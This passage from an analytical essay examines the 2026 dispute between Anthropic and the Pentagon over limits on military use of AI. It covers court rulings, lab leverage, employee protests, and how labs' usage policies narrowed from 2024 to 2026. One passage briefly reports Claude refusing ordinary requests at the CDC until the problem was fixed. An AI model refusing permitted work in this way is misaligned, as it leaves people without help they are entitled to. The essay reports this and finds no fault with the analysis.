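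As the court later pointed out, these threats contradict each other, because blacklisting treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and compulsion treats it as essential. But both weaken the lab's bargaining position. Blacklisting increases what the lab would lose if talks failed, and compulsion reduces what the customer would lose, since it would get the product anyway.

Amodei replied on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He added that the company had never objected to particular military operations. The dispute was over general terms, so it provides little evidence about whether a supplier can influence how an army fights.

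### The ban and the talks that continued

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting. OpenAI announced its own deal that night.

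Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

The Pentagon kept negotiating after Hegseth made the designation official on March 3 under two laws. Michael had written a memo on March 2 calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but on March 4 he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. The Pentagon was using Claude in a war at the time, and it apparently still had something to lose.

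Anthropic had much more to lose. It told the court that the full ban would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

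These estimates come from a party to the lawsuit, and government lawyers argued that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the ban. The court gave this little weight because most of the growth came after it blocked the ban in March. Either way, most of the business at risk was with private companies that also sold to the government, and the military contract itself was a small part.

### What the courts decided

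Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because one of the two laws sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the District Court issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the first law. The injunction neither required the Pentagon to keep using Claude nor stopped it from switching to other suppliers.

The appeals court refused similar help on April 8. According to the case history of the D.C. Circuit proceedings, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, in which the court says a refusal by Anthropic prompted the designation. The ruling left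 Anthropic excluded from Pentagon work under one law, although it was protected from exclusion under the other.

The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the D.C. Circuit combined the two petitions.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims, rejecting only the claim that the president had exceeded his powers. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and a supply chain risk came up only after the disagreement reached the press. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

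Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the ban by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. A threat can change a supplier's behavior only if giving in makes the threat go away, so if Lin was right, the ban was useful mainly as a warning to other companies.

Thayer thought the ruling gave too little weight to the military's operational concerns, but agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review.

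On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the judges thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

The majority's view that a supplier's motives don't matter under the second law depended on how it read two words in that law. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. In her dissent, Henderson thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling could turn a law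 against foreign spying into a way of pressuring contractors.

| | District Court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether the process was fair | No notice or hearing before the ban | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest it |
| Result | The first designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on dealings with contractors are unlawful | The second designation stands |

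The August ruling protects what Hirschman calls voice, because the government may not punish a supplier for criticizing policy. The September ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to insist on limits, even politely, because refusing to drop them can itself justify exclusion.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems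 and its contractors' military work, but the August ruling protects Anthropic's other business with federal agencies and defense companies.

If the lab wins the rehearing, the court can cancel the penalty, which would move the lab from the fourth row of the table to the third. That would not bring the Pentagon back as a customer or make it dependent on Claude again, now that other models have replaced it.

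The government has also limited the remaining suppliers' bargaining power. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes a presidential memo from June that bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. A lab can still decline the next contract, but it can no longer lawfully threaten to withdraw suddenly.

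### The government still wanted Mythos

While the ban was in court, Anthropic built a model, Mythos, that the government badly wanted. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials. It later gave government partners access and spent substantial resources on securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together.

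According to news reports in the District Court's record, the White House budget office started preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which had banned Anthropic, the company that makes Mythos. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyers defended the ban in the D.C. Circuit in May while the administration was still working out how to adopt Mythos.

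A lab's leverage therefore depends on how hard its product is to replace. Several companies' models could replace Claude for summarizing documents, but the government evidently thought Mythos offered something it could not easily get elsewhere. A lab that stays ahead of its rivals in one important area is hard to shut out completely, whatever its legal status.

That did not get the ban lifted, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in June. Anthropic also does not appear to have made access to Mythos conditional on better treatment. Doing so would have meant leaving important software open to attack to win a contract dispute, which would have been awkward for a company that says its purpose is to reduce severe risks. A safety-focused lab may be least willing to withhold the products that give it the most leverage.

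The same problem arose with Claude. Amodei's offer to help with the handover protected soldiers who relied on the software, but it also signaled to the Pentagon that a breakdown would cause it little disruption.

### Did the leverage work?

If the purpose of supplying the military was to make it accept two limits, the strategy failed, judging by what the Pentagon did. The limits lasted only until the Pentagon seriously objected to them. It then chose to lose its only classified model rather than accept them, and other suppliers soon took over most of the work.

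A more favorable interpretation is that Anthropic kept its limits. It never agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, even when threatened with the loss of billions of dollars. This is good evidence that the company meant what it said, which many critics had doubted. But it isn't evidence of bargaining power, because a lab that had never sold to the military would also have kept its model out of those uses, without a dispute with the Pentagon.

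The best argument that supplying the military gives a lab bargaining power is indirect. On March 2 the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's additional clause on domestic surveillance, which goes beyond existing law. The Pentagon was at war and had just expelled its only supplier of classified models, so losing OpenAI too would have seriously harmed it. Anthropic's refusal may have given OpenAI the bargaining power to get the clause. Public criticism of the deal probably helped as well, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

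Supplying may also have left Anthropic worse off than abstaining would have. Google declined to renew its Maven contract in 2018, and the Pentagon did not ban the company from defense work. A lab that abstained would probably never have received the ultimatum, because it would have had no military contract to renegotiate and no model inside a classified system for officials to worry about.

A lab that refused to supply the military would still have faced some risk. Many defense contractors use general business software, so an order like Hegseth's against dealing with Anthropic would have hurt any large AI company. The Defense Production Act also covers companies that don't already supply the military. Constantin reports that the US ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, which cut off developers in India overnight. The comparison with Google is weak because AI was far less important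 to the Pentagon in 2018, so the Pentagon had much less reason to fight over a supplier.

In the formula for when supplying is better, leverage lowers c, the net side cost. The dispute suggests that once rivals have their clearances, a lab's leverage over uses the customer cares about is close to zero. It may have more leverage over changes the customer doesn't mind making, such as better testing. The lab's lost revenue is a loss to the world only to the extent that the money would have paid for something valuable, such as safety research.

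All of this evidence comes from one dispute with one government. The Pentagon accepted the same limits under two presidents before it fought them, and another defense secretary might have quietly let the contract end.

### If several labs held the same limits

A single lab has little leverage because the government can go to its rivals. It would have more if those rivals insisted on the same limits. Suppose there are four labs, and removing a limit is worth $200 million a year to the government. If one lab refuses to remove it, the government uses its second choice and loses $50 million. If two refuse, it loses $120 million. If three refuse, only the weakest lab is left and the government loses $400 million, so it does better to accept the limit. The government would also find it harder to punish the labs, because blacklisting three of its four suppliers would mostly hurt the government itself.

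The group would be hard to keep together. If four labs each earn $100 million a year from the customer, the first to leave the group could take over the others' business and earn up to $400 million a year. Each lab knows the others have this incentive, which gives it a reason to sign first. Even if all four stay united, the customer can limit its losses by using open-weight models.

In late February 2026, two of the four labs seemed to agree on red lines. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's, but OpenAI then signed its own deal. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI lab. That would have given the labs a common set of limits, though with the weaker wording on autonomous weapons that OpenAI had accepted. xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. There is no public evidence that the companies negotiated together or agreed to refuse together.

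The D.C. Circuit's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who wrote in their personal capacities, and from four technology trade associations, including CCIA. Trade associations also told the District Court that their members feared similar treatment. These supporters defended Anthropic's right to refuse, but they did not commit any other company to refusing.

An agreement to refuse could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a joint refusal to sell except on agreed terms. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. They argued that better pay would mean better representation for their clients, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990),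 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal.

Good intentions about safety are not an automatic antitrust defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe.

The labs would have a better case than the lawyers or the engineers, because a ban on mass surveillance does not raise prices. They could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by Black residents demanding equal rights. But those residents were customers seeking political change, while the labs would be competitors refusing to sell. It is uncertain how a court would rule, and the Justice Department, which enforces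 the Sherman Act, is part of the government that the labs would be refusing to supply.

Labs can lawfully reach the same result in other ways. Each can adopt and publish the limits independently, as long as the labs have not agreed to do so. They can also lobby Congress together for a law that binds every supplier, which would remove the advantage a lab gains by dropping the limits. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defense for certain voluntary agreements made for national defense, but the government has to approve those agreements, so the defense doesn't help labs whose limits the Pentagon opposes.

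## Effects on staff, hiring and safety work inside the lab

The argument for supplying depends on the lab staying more careful than its rivals. Military customers could make it less careful by changing who works there, what its researchers can study, where its money comes from and how outsiders see it. Suppose the lab's model initially does 80% as much harm as a rival's, and the lab then loses a quarter of its remaining advantage each year. After three years the model does about 92% as much harm. At a replacement rate of 0.9, abstaining would by then be better even if supplying had no other drawbacks.

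### Who leaves and who stays

If people who object to military work quit or never apply, a smaller share of the staff will object, and managers will meet less resistance to the next contract. Hiring may matter more than resignations at companies that grow quickly. If 30% of a lab's staff object and the lab doubles in size, with 15% of the new hires objecting, the share falls to 22.5% even if nobody resigns.

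How many people a contract drives away probably depends on what it covers. In a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics. In a 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most US AI professionals were positive or neutral about working with the Pentagon. Both surveys predate the sale of chatbots to armies, but they suggest that few employees would leave over a contract for scheduling truck repairs. An "any lawful use" clause, however, leaves staff unable to tell which kind of work they are supporting.

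The largest protest of 2026 began when Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*). By signing together, they hoped to show each company that the other's staff would support a refusal.

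The Decoder reported early totals of nearly 50 signatures on the open letter from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The number later reached almost a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told staff on the afternoon of February 27 that an agreement might be emerging, and he announced it a few hours later.

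Google held out for two more months. In April, more than 560 employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that classified networks are cut off from the internet, so harmful uses could happen without their knowledge (ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*). Google signed a classified deal on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

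About a thousand people eventually signed the April letter, compared with nearly 4,000 who signed the Maven petition in 2018, when Google had roughly half as many employees. The decline could mean that objectors had left or stopped applying, but there are other explanations. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some staff had not heard of the letter or the deal. The number of signatures therefore depends on fear and awareness as well as opinion.

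At least three people resigned and publicly cited a Pentagon deal. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI on March 7. She thought AI had an important role in national security, but wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got" (The Next Web's *OpenAI's robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026)). She also said that OpenAI had announced the agreement before sufficiently defining the guardrails, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI responded that she had managed hardware and operations in its robotics division and was not a researcher (The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026)).

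René Mayrhofer, a director at Google, resigned in June over the company's AI deal with the Pentagon. He complained that top managers made such decisions without debating them or telling staff (*A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026). Others objected but did not leave at once. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there and wondered how he was supposed to do his job that day (IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*).

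*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of trying to change a lab from inside. Alex Turner, another DeepMind scientist, describes a petition, signed by about 250 colleagues, that asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose a deal without limits. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules, which would have created a review body. Executives could have overruled its advice, but only if they disclosed this to the company's AI staff in a yearly report. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment. He resigned after Google signed the deal.

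Turner concluded that involving safety-minded executives had not produced one binding limit. This is one side's account, and Turner couldn't see every internal discussion. He also reported that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review, so internal objections may still stop some projects. Dean left Google by August, but Turner noted that no public information links his departure to the deal.

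Three resignations are too few to change the average opinion at companies this large. They may still matter if the people who leave are hard to replace or unusually concerned about safety. Turner, for example, had trained at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a leading academic safety group. The people most willing to resign over a military contract may also be the most willing to oppose releasing a dangerous model.

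Staff who stay may change their minds. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, argues that employees' views drift toward their colleagues' and that owning company shares makes it harder to judge risks objectively. The essay is about labs in general and contains no measurements, so it gives a reason to expect this effect from military work but doesn't show that it happens.

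Customers could also favor labs whose staff protest less, which would win those labs more contracts. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the 2018 protest and because its researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But the Pentagon signed with Google less than six weeks later, so the protests at most delayed the deal.

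Some Google DeepMind employees in Britain want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98% of voting union members at the lab supported a bid for union recognition, which would cover about 1,000 staff in London. Google noted that the wider workforce had not voted. The workers also asked for an independent ethics body and an end to US and Israeli military use of Google's AI. A right to refuse would reduce the pressure on objectors to leave, but colleagues with fewer doubts would then do the military work.

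### Secrecy and safety research

Safety researchers improve models by finding a failure, reproducing it and publishing the results so that others can check them. Classified work makes each step harder. Anthropic could not see the prompts that military users gave Claude Gov, so it depended on those users to report problems. The company told the District Court that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, government customers had "only ever" given positive feedback on Claude's performance. Anthropic offered this as evidence that customers were satisfied, but it may also mean that the company learned little about how Claude fails in military work.

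Security clearances limit who can investigate a failure even when someone reports it. The US government normally grants them only to citizens, while AI labs recruit from around the world and DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A lab's best expert on a kind of error may not be allowed to read the transcript where it occurred. How often this happens isn't public, and there is no count of safety papers that classification has delayed or prevented.

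Google's contract may affect safety work more directly. Turner wrote that the company had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that the contract requires Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. The people who build a filter could then have to weaken it for a purpose they aren't allowed to know. Bullock saw no such requirement in the parts of its contract that OpenAI had published, though he cautioned that they were only a small portion.

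Barak (2026), an OpenAI researcher, argues in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that military work could improve safety research. He would have preferred his company to stay out of weapons and spying, and he wrote that secrecy makes abuse much harder to detect. But he saw the attention on OpenAI's deal as a chance to treat AI-enabled mass surveillance as a risk like biological weapons and cyberattacks, with tests, safeguards and regular public reporting on the process.

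A commenter on Barak's post doubted the comparison because a request for help with a pathogen often looks dangerous, while each step of a surveillance program can look like ordinary data analysis. The commenter also thought a classified system that kept no records of users' prompts was a poor place for a lab to first attempt this kind of detection. Barak accepted that the methods would have to differ and said it was too soon to declare victory. His proposal would be useful if OpenAI published such tests and other labs adopted them, but OpenAI could also develop them without a military contract.

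The evidence that government customers improve security is somewhat better. Anthropic had to pass the government's security vetting and obtain its cloud authorization for Claude. These controls can help protect a company's systems, including the files that make up a model, from spies and thieves. The Pentagon also sent Anthropic feedback on its models. The vetting and testing are documented, but their effect on the company's overall security is not, and banks and hospitals demand many of the same protections.

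A lab may learn more from unclassified government work than from classified work. For example, Anthropic learned that Claude was refusing requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped fix the problem. A lab that wants demanding users for its research could start with civilian agencies, where more of its staff can examine what went wrong.

### Contract revenue and the cost of a ban

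A lab that depends on the military for money will find it hard to refuse the next request. So far, direct contracts have been small compared with the labs' total revenue. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. Particle News reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion by June. The agreement could have supplied at most about 0.7% of revenue at the first rate and 0.2% at the second.

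*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Three months of the Pentagon agreement would have been worth 0.15% of that.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google each received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount in one year, it would have made up about 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was then about $10 billion. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would have been less than 0.1%, based on 2024 revenue of about $350 billion.

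These figures leave out sales through cloud providers and prime contractors, and purchases by other agencies. A small contract can also matter a lot to the team that runs it, whose jobs and promotions depend on keeping the customer. But losing one of these agreements would not bankrupt any lab, and Anthropic's refusal in February is direct evidence that revenue did not determine its decision.

A government ban can cost a lab far more than losing the contract. If the full ban had cost Anthropic $2 billion in 2026, the low end of the company's estimate, the loss would have been about 14% of its annualized revenue in February. Even if Anthropic exaggerated somewhat because it was in a lawsuit, the estimate suggests that the threat of punishment gives the government much more power over a lab than its spending does.

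That threat may have influenced Google. Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the government could blacklist Anthropic, it could use the same threat in every later negotiation with Google. Nolan noted that Google could defend its deal by arguing that refusing would have carried serious legal and business risks. Google has not said publicly that it signed because it feared a ban.

### Customers and recruits after February 2026

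The dispute changed the reputations of both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to customer boycotts of ChatGPT and staff dissent. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* later reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in valuation and that OpenAI had reportedly missed some internal revenue and user targets. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, replied that it was seeing a "vertical wall of demand". Missed targets can have many causes, and none of this establishes how many users left because of the deal.

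Anthropic's sales grew quickly after the ban, so the dispute probably didn't ruin its reputation. But sales grew so fast that a moderate effect would be hard to see in the total. They rose from $14 billion to $47 billion in about three and a half months, or about 41% a month. At that rate, a 10% gain or loss from the dispute would equal about eight days of growth.

Growth slowed to 45% over the whole third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this to users' dislike of some Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI and other problems unrelated to the military. Harm to particular customer relationships is easier to see, since many business customers told Anthropic they were worried and at least one partner switched to a competitor's model. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and that customers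 might delay purchases or demand extra protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that such warnings are partly routine.

The public evidence on hiring consists mostly of individual moves. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic within a week of OpenAI's deal. He said that many of the people he most trusted had gone there and that he wanted to return to hands-on research (exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026)). He did not mention the Pentagon in that explanation. Measuring an effect on hiring would require figures on applications, accepted offers and departures before and after February.

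Anthropic's stand could plausibly help it recruit and keep people who care about safety, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab's principles are sincere until the lab has to give something up for them. Suppose a job applicant thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere lab would refuse the Pentagon's demand 90% of the time and an insincere one 20%. The applicant should then be about 82% confident that the lab is sincere if it refuses, and about 11% confident if it signs.

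Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. In his leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and praised Anthropic for keeping its red lines. Government lawyers later cited the memo in court, so leaders in a similar dispute may become less frank with their employees.

Turner, who never worked at Anthropic, contrasted its refusal with Google's decision to sign. Dean, Hassabis and other senior figures at Google had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argued that when people who make such a pledge stay silent as their company sells unrestricted AI to the military, colleagues and customers learn to trust the next promise less.

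## Does participation make military use of AI seem normal?

A lab that supplies the military may also change what people outside the lab consider acceptable. A practice is normalized when it once needed special justification but comes to seem ordinary. According to this objection, a lab known for caution can normalize military AI more than a weapons maker can, because nobody expects a weapons maker to refuse the work.

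When a safety-focused lab signs a military contract, its rivals can expect less criticism for signing their own. Officials can cite the lab's reputation when someone asks whether their systems are safe. The American Psychological Association may have lent credibility to US interrogations in a similar way after 2001. The terms the lab accepts also become the starting point for the next negotiation.

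The replacement argument assumes that rivals sell less if the careful lab sells, but normalization would lead them to sell more. Even a weak effect could matter. In the earlier calculation with a replacement rate of 0.9, supplying was better only if its side effects caused less than 10 units of harm. If the lab's example made it ten percentage points more likely that another company would add 100 units of harm, the expected harm would be 10 units, enough to cancel the advantage of supplying.

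### How one lab could bring in others

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how one person's decision can set off many others. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. But if the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, nobody would join the person who broke the window.

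Now suppose five labs each start selling to the military once a certain number of the others, their threshold, do. The careful lab has a threshold of 0, perhaps because it believes, as Amodei does, that most military use is good. It is listed first in each row of the table.

| Thresholds of the five labs | Labs that sell | Labs that sell if the careful lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 0 |
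| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 4 |

If the labs' thresholds run from 0 to 4, the careful lab's participation leads all the others to join, and its refusal would keep them all out. If the lab that was waiting for one example waits for two instead, the careful lab remains the only supplier. But if a second lab is willing to go first, the careful lab's refusal doesn't keep any other lab out.

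By early 2026 the last row was the most realistic, because xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and did not seem to need anyone's example. It is harder to say which row fits 2024. Outsiders can't observe a company's threshold, and Granovetter warned against inferring people's motives from what a group does, since two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently. Macy and Evtushenko's later *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* suggests that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small gaps. For example, a lab might sign because it has a new chief executive or a bad quarter, and that could restart a spread that had stopped.

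### The policy changes of 2024 to 2026

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company removed "military and warfare" in an unannounced rewrite, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. The company also wanted to discuss national security uses that fit its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The new policy still prohibited developing or using weapons with the service.

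In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. It justified the exceptions with examples such as fighting human trafficking and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The company kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

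Meta changed its position that November, opening its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Anyone could already download the models, but Meta's terms had prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses, as Mobile World Live reported. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that China and other competitors were racing to develop open models of their own. He expected a worldwide standard to emerge "whether the United States engages or not", which is the replacement argument applied to a country. Gizmodo linked the announcement to the Chinese military's use of Llama.

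In the same week, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies would get access to Claude through Palantir's platform. The stated purpose was to process large amounts of data and help officials make better-informed decisions. Anthropic's head of sales said the company was proud to bring "responsible AI solutions" to classified systems. A critic could cite this as a very clear example of a lab lending its reputation to a customer.

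On February 4, 2025, Google removed its 2018 promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. Google's *Responsible AI* gave other reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published common principles, and there was a global competition in which "democracies should lead". It did not mention the promises Google had dropped.

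On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, citing its "commercial-first approach" to adopting AI (CDAO, 2025). That October, Anthropic was planning to let the Defense Department use Claude Gov for cyber operations with a human in the loop. A source told Axios that models across the industry had become capable and reliable enough for the company to allow more uses safely (*Scoop*, 2025).

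xAI reached a classified deal in February 2026, and OpenAI announced its own a few days later. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs, and that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries were adopting them. Google signed in April, for "any lawful government purpose" according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed them in a July letter to Hegseth as SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

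The labs' own limits narrowed over these two years.

| Company | Earlier limit | After the first change | Stated limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No weapons development, no "military and warfare" | No developing or using weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons |
| Anthropic | One general policy for all customers | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed, but no designing or using weapons | No fully autonomous weapons |
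| Google | No AI for weapons or surveillance | Pledge removed | Reportedly any lawful purpose |

In 2024, both OpenAI and Anthropic banned the use of their models for weapons in general. By 2026, both objected only to autonomous weapons, and Amodei said that recommending targets to an officer did not violate Anthropic's policies. This change is the best evidence that participation moves the starting point for later negotiations. Each step had its own justification, but a lab that had proposed in 2023 to help choose bombing targets would have had to justify the proposal at much greater length.

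### Imitation or a common cause?

OpenAI loosened its policy first, Anthropic followed five months later, then Meta and then Google. This order is consistent with imitation, but also with each company responding separately to the same pressure.

The change of government explains only some of the changes in the companies' policies and contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all changed their policies while Joe Biden was president, Meta the day before the 2024 election. The new administration may have influenced when Google dropped its pledge, and Hegseth's order of January 2026 is the direct reason the later contracts allow any lawful use.

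Improvements in AI models explain the record better. Armies had little reason to want a chatbot before 2023, and Anthropic's plans in October 2025 reportedly depended on improved reliability. Fear of China clearly mattered to Meta, and Google and OpenAI used similar reasoning about foreign competition. But neither OpenAI's explanation in January 2024 nor Anthropic's in June 2024 relied on that reasoning, so it explains the later changes better.

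The customer is another common cause. Four companies won awards on the same day in July 2025 because one office had decided to buy from all of them. The Pentagon also announced the eight agreements of May 2026 together, although some of the companies had signed earlier.

In their announcements, none of the companies cited a rival's sales as a reason for its own, but a company might not admit to copying a competitor. Google came closest when it said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". The more rivals sell similar models, the easier it is for a project to pass that test. OpenAI hoped that the terms it negotiated would "help create a pathway for other labs" to work with the Pentagon, which comes close to saying openly that its deal should make the next one easier.

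Similar wording is weaker evidence that participation makes military use seem normal. Google's phrase about democracies resembles one that critics have quoted from earlier arguments for military AI, citing an article Amodei co-wrote in January 2025. Google may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic, or both companies may have said what US officials wanted to hear.

Anthropic's expulsion is another test. In the first row of the threshold table, all five labs end up selling, one of them only because the other four do. If any of those four left, the fifth should leave too, and the rest could follow one by one. That did not happen in 2026. OpenAI signed on the day of the ban, Google signed two months later, and more companies joined in May. Either these suppliers had low thresholds, or a company that has started selling finds it hard to stop. Granovetter's simplest model does not allow for leaving,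 so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Warren's letter contains evidence that the Pentagon tried to use the same effect against Anthropic. She quoted a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the May deals would push the company to drop its reservations about "any lawful use". Anthropic did not drop them, but a lab with less conviction might have.

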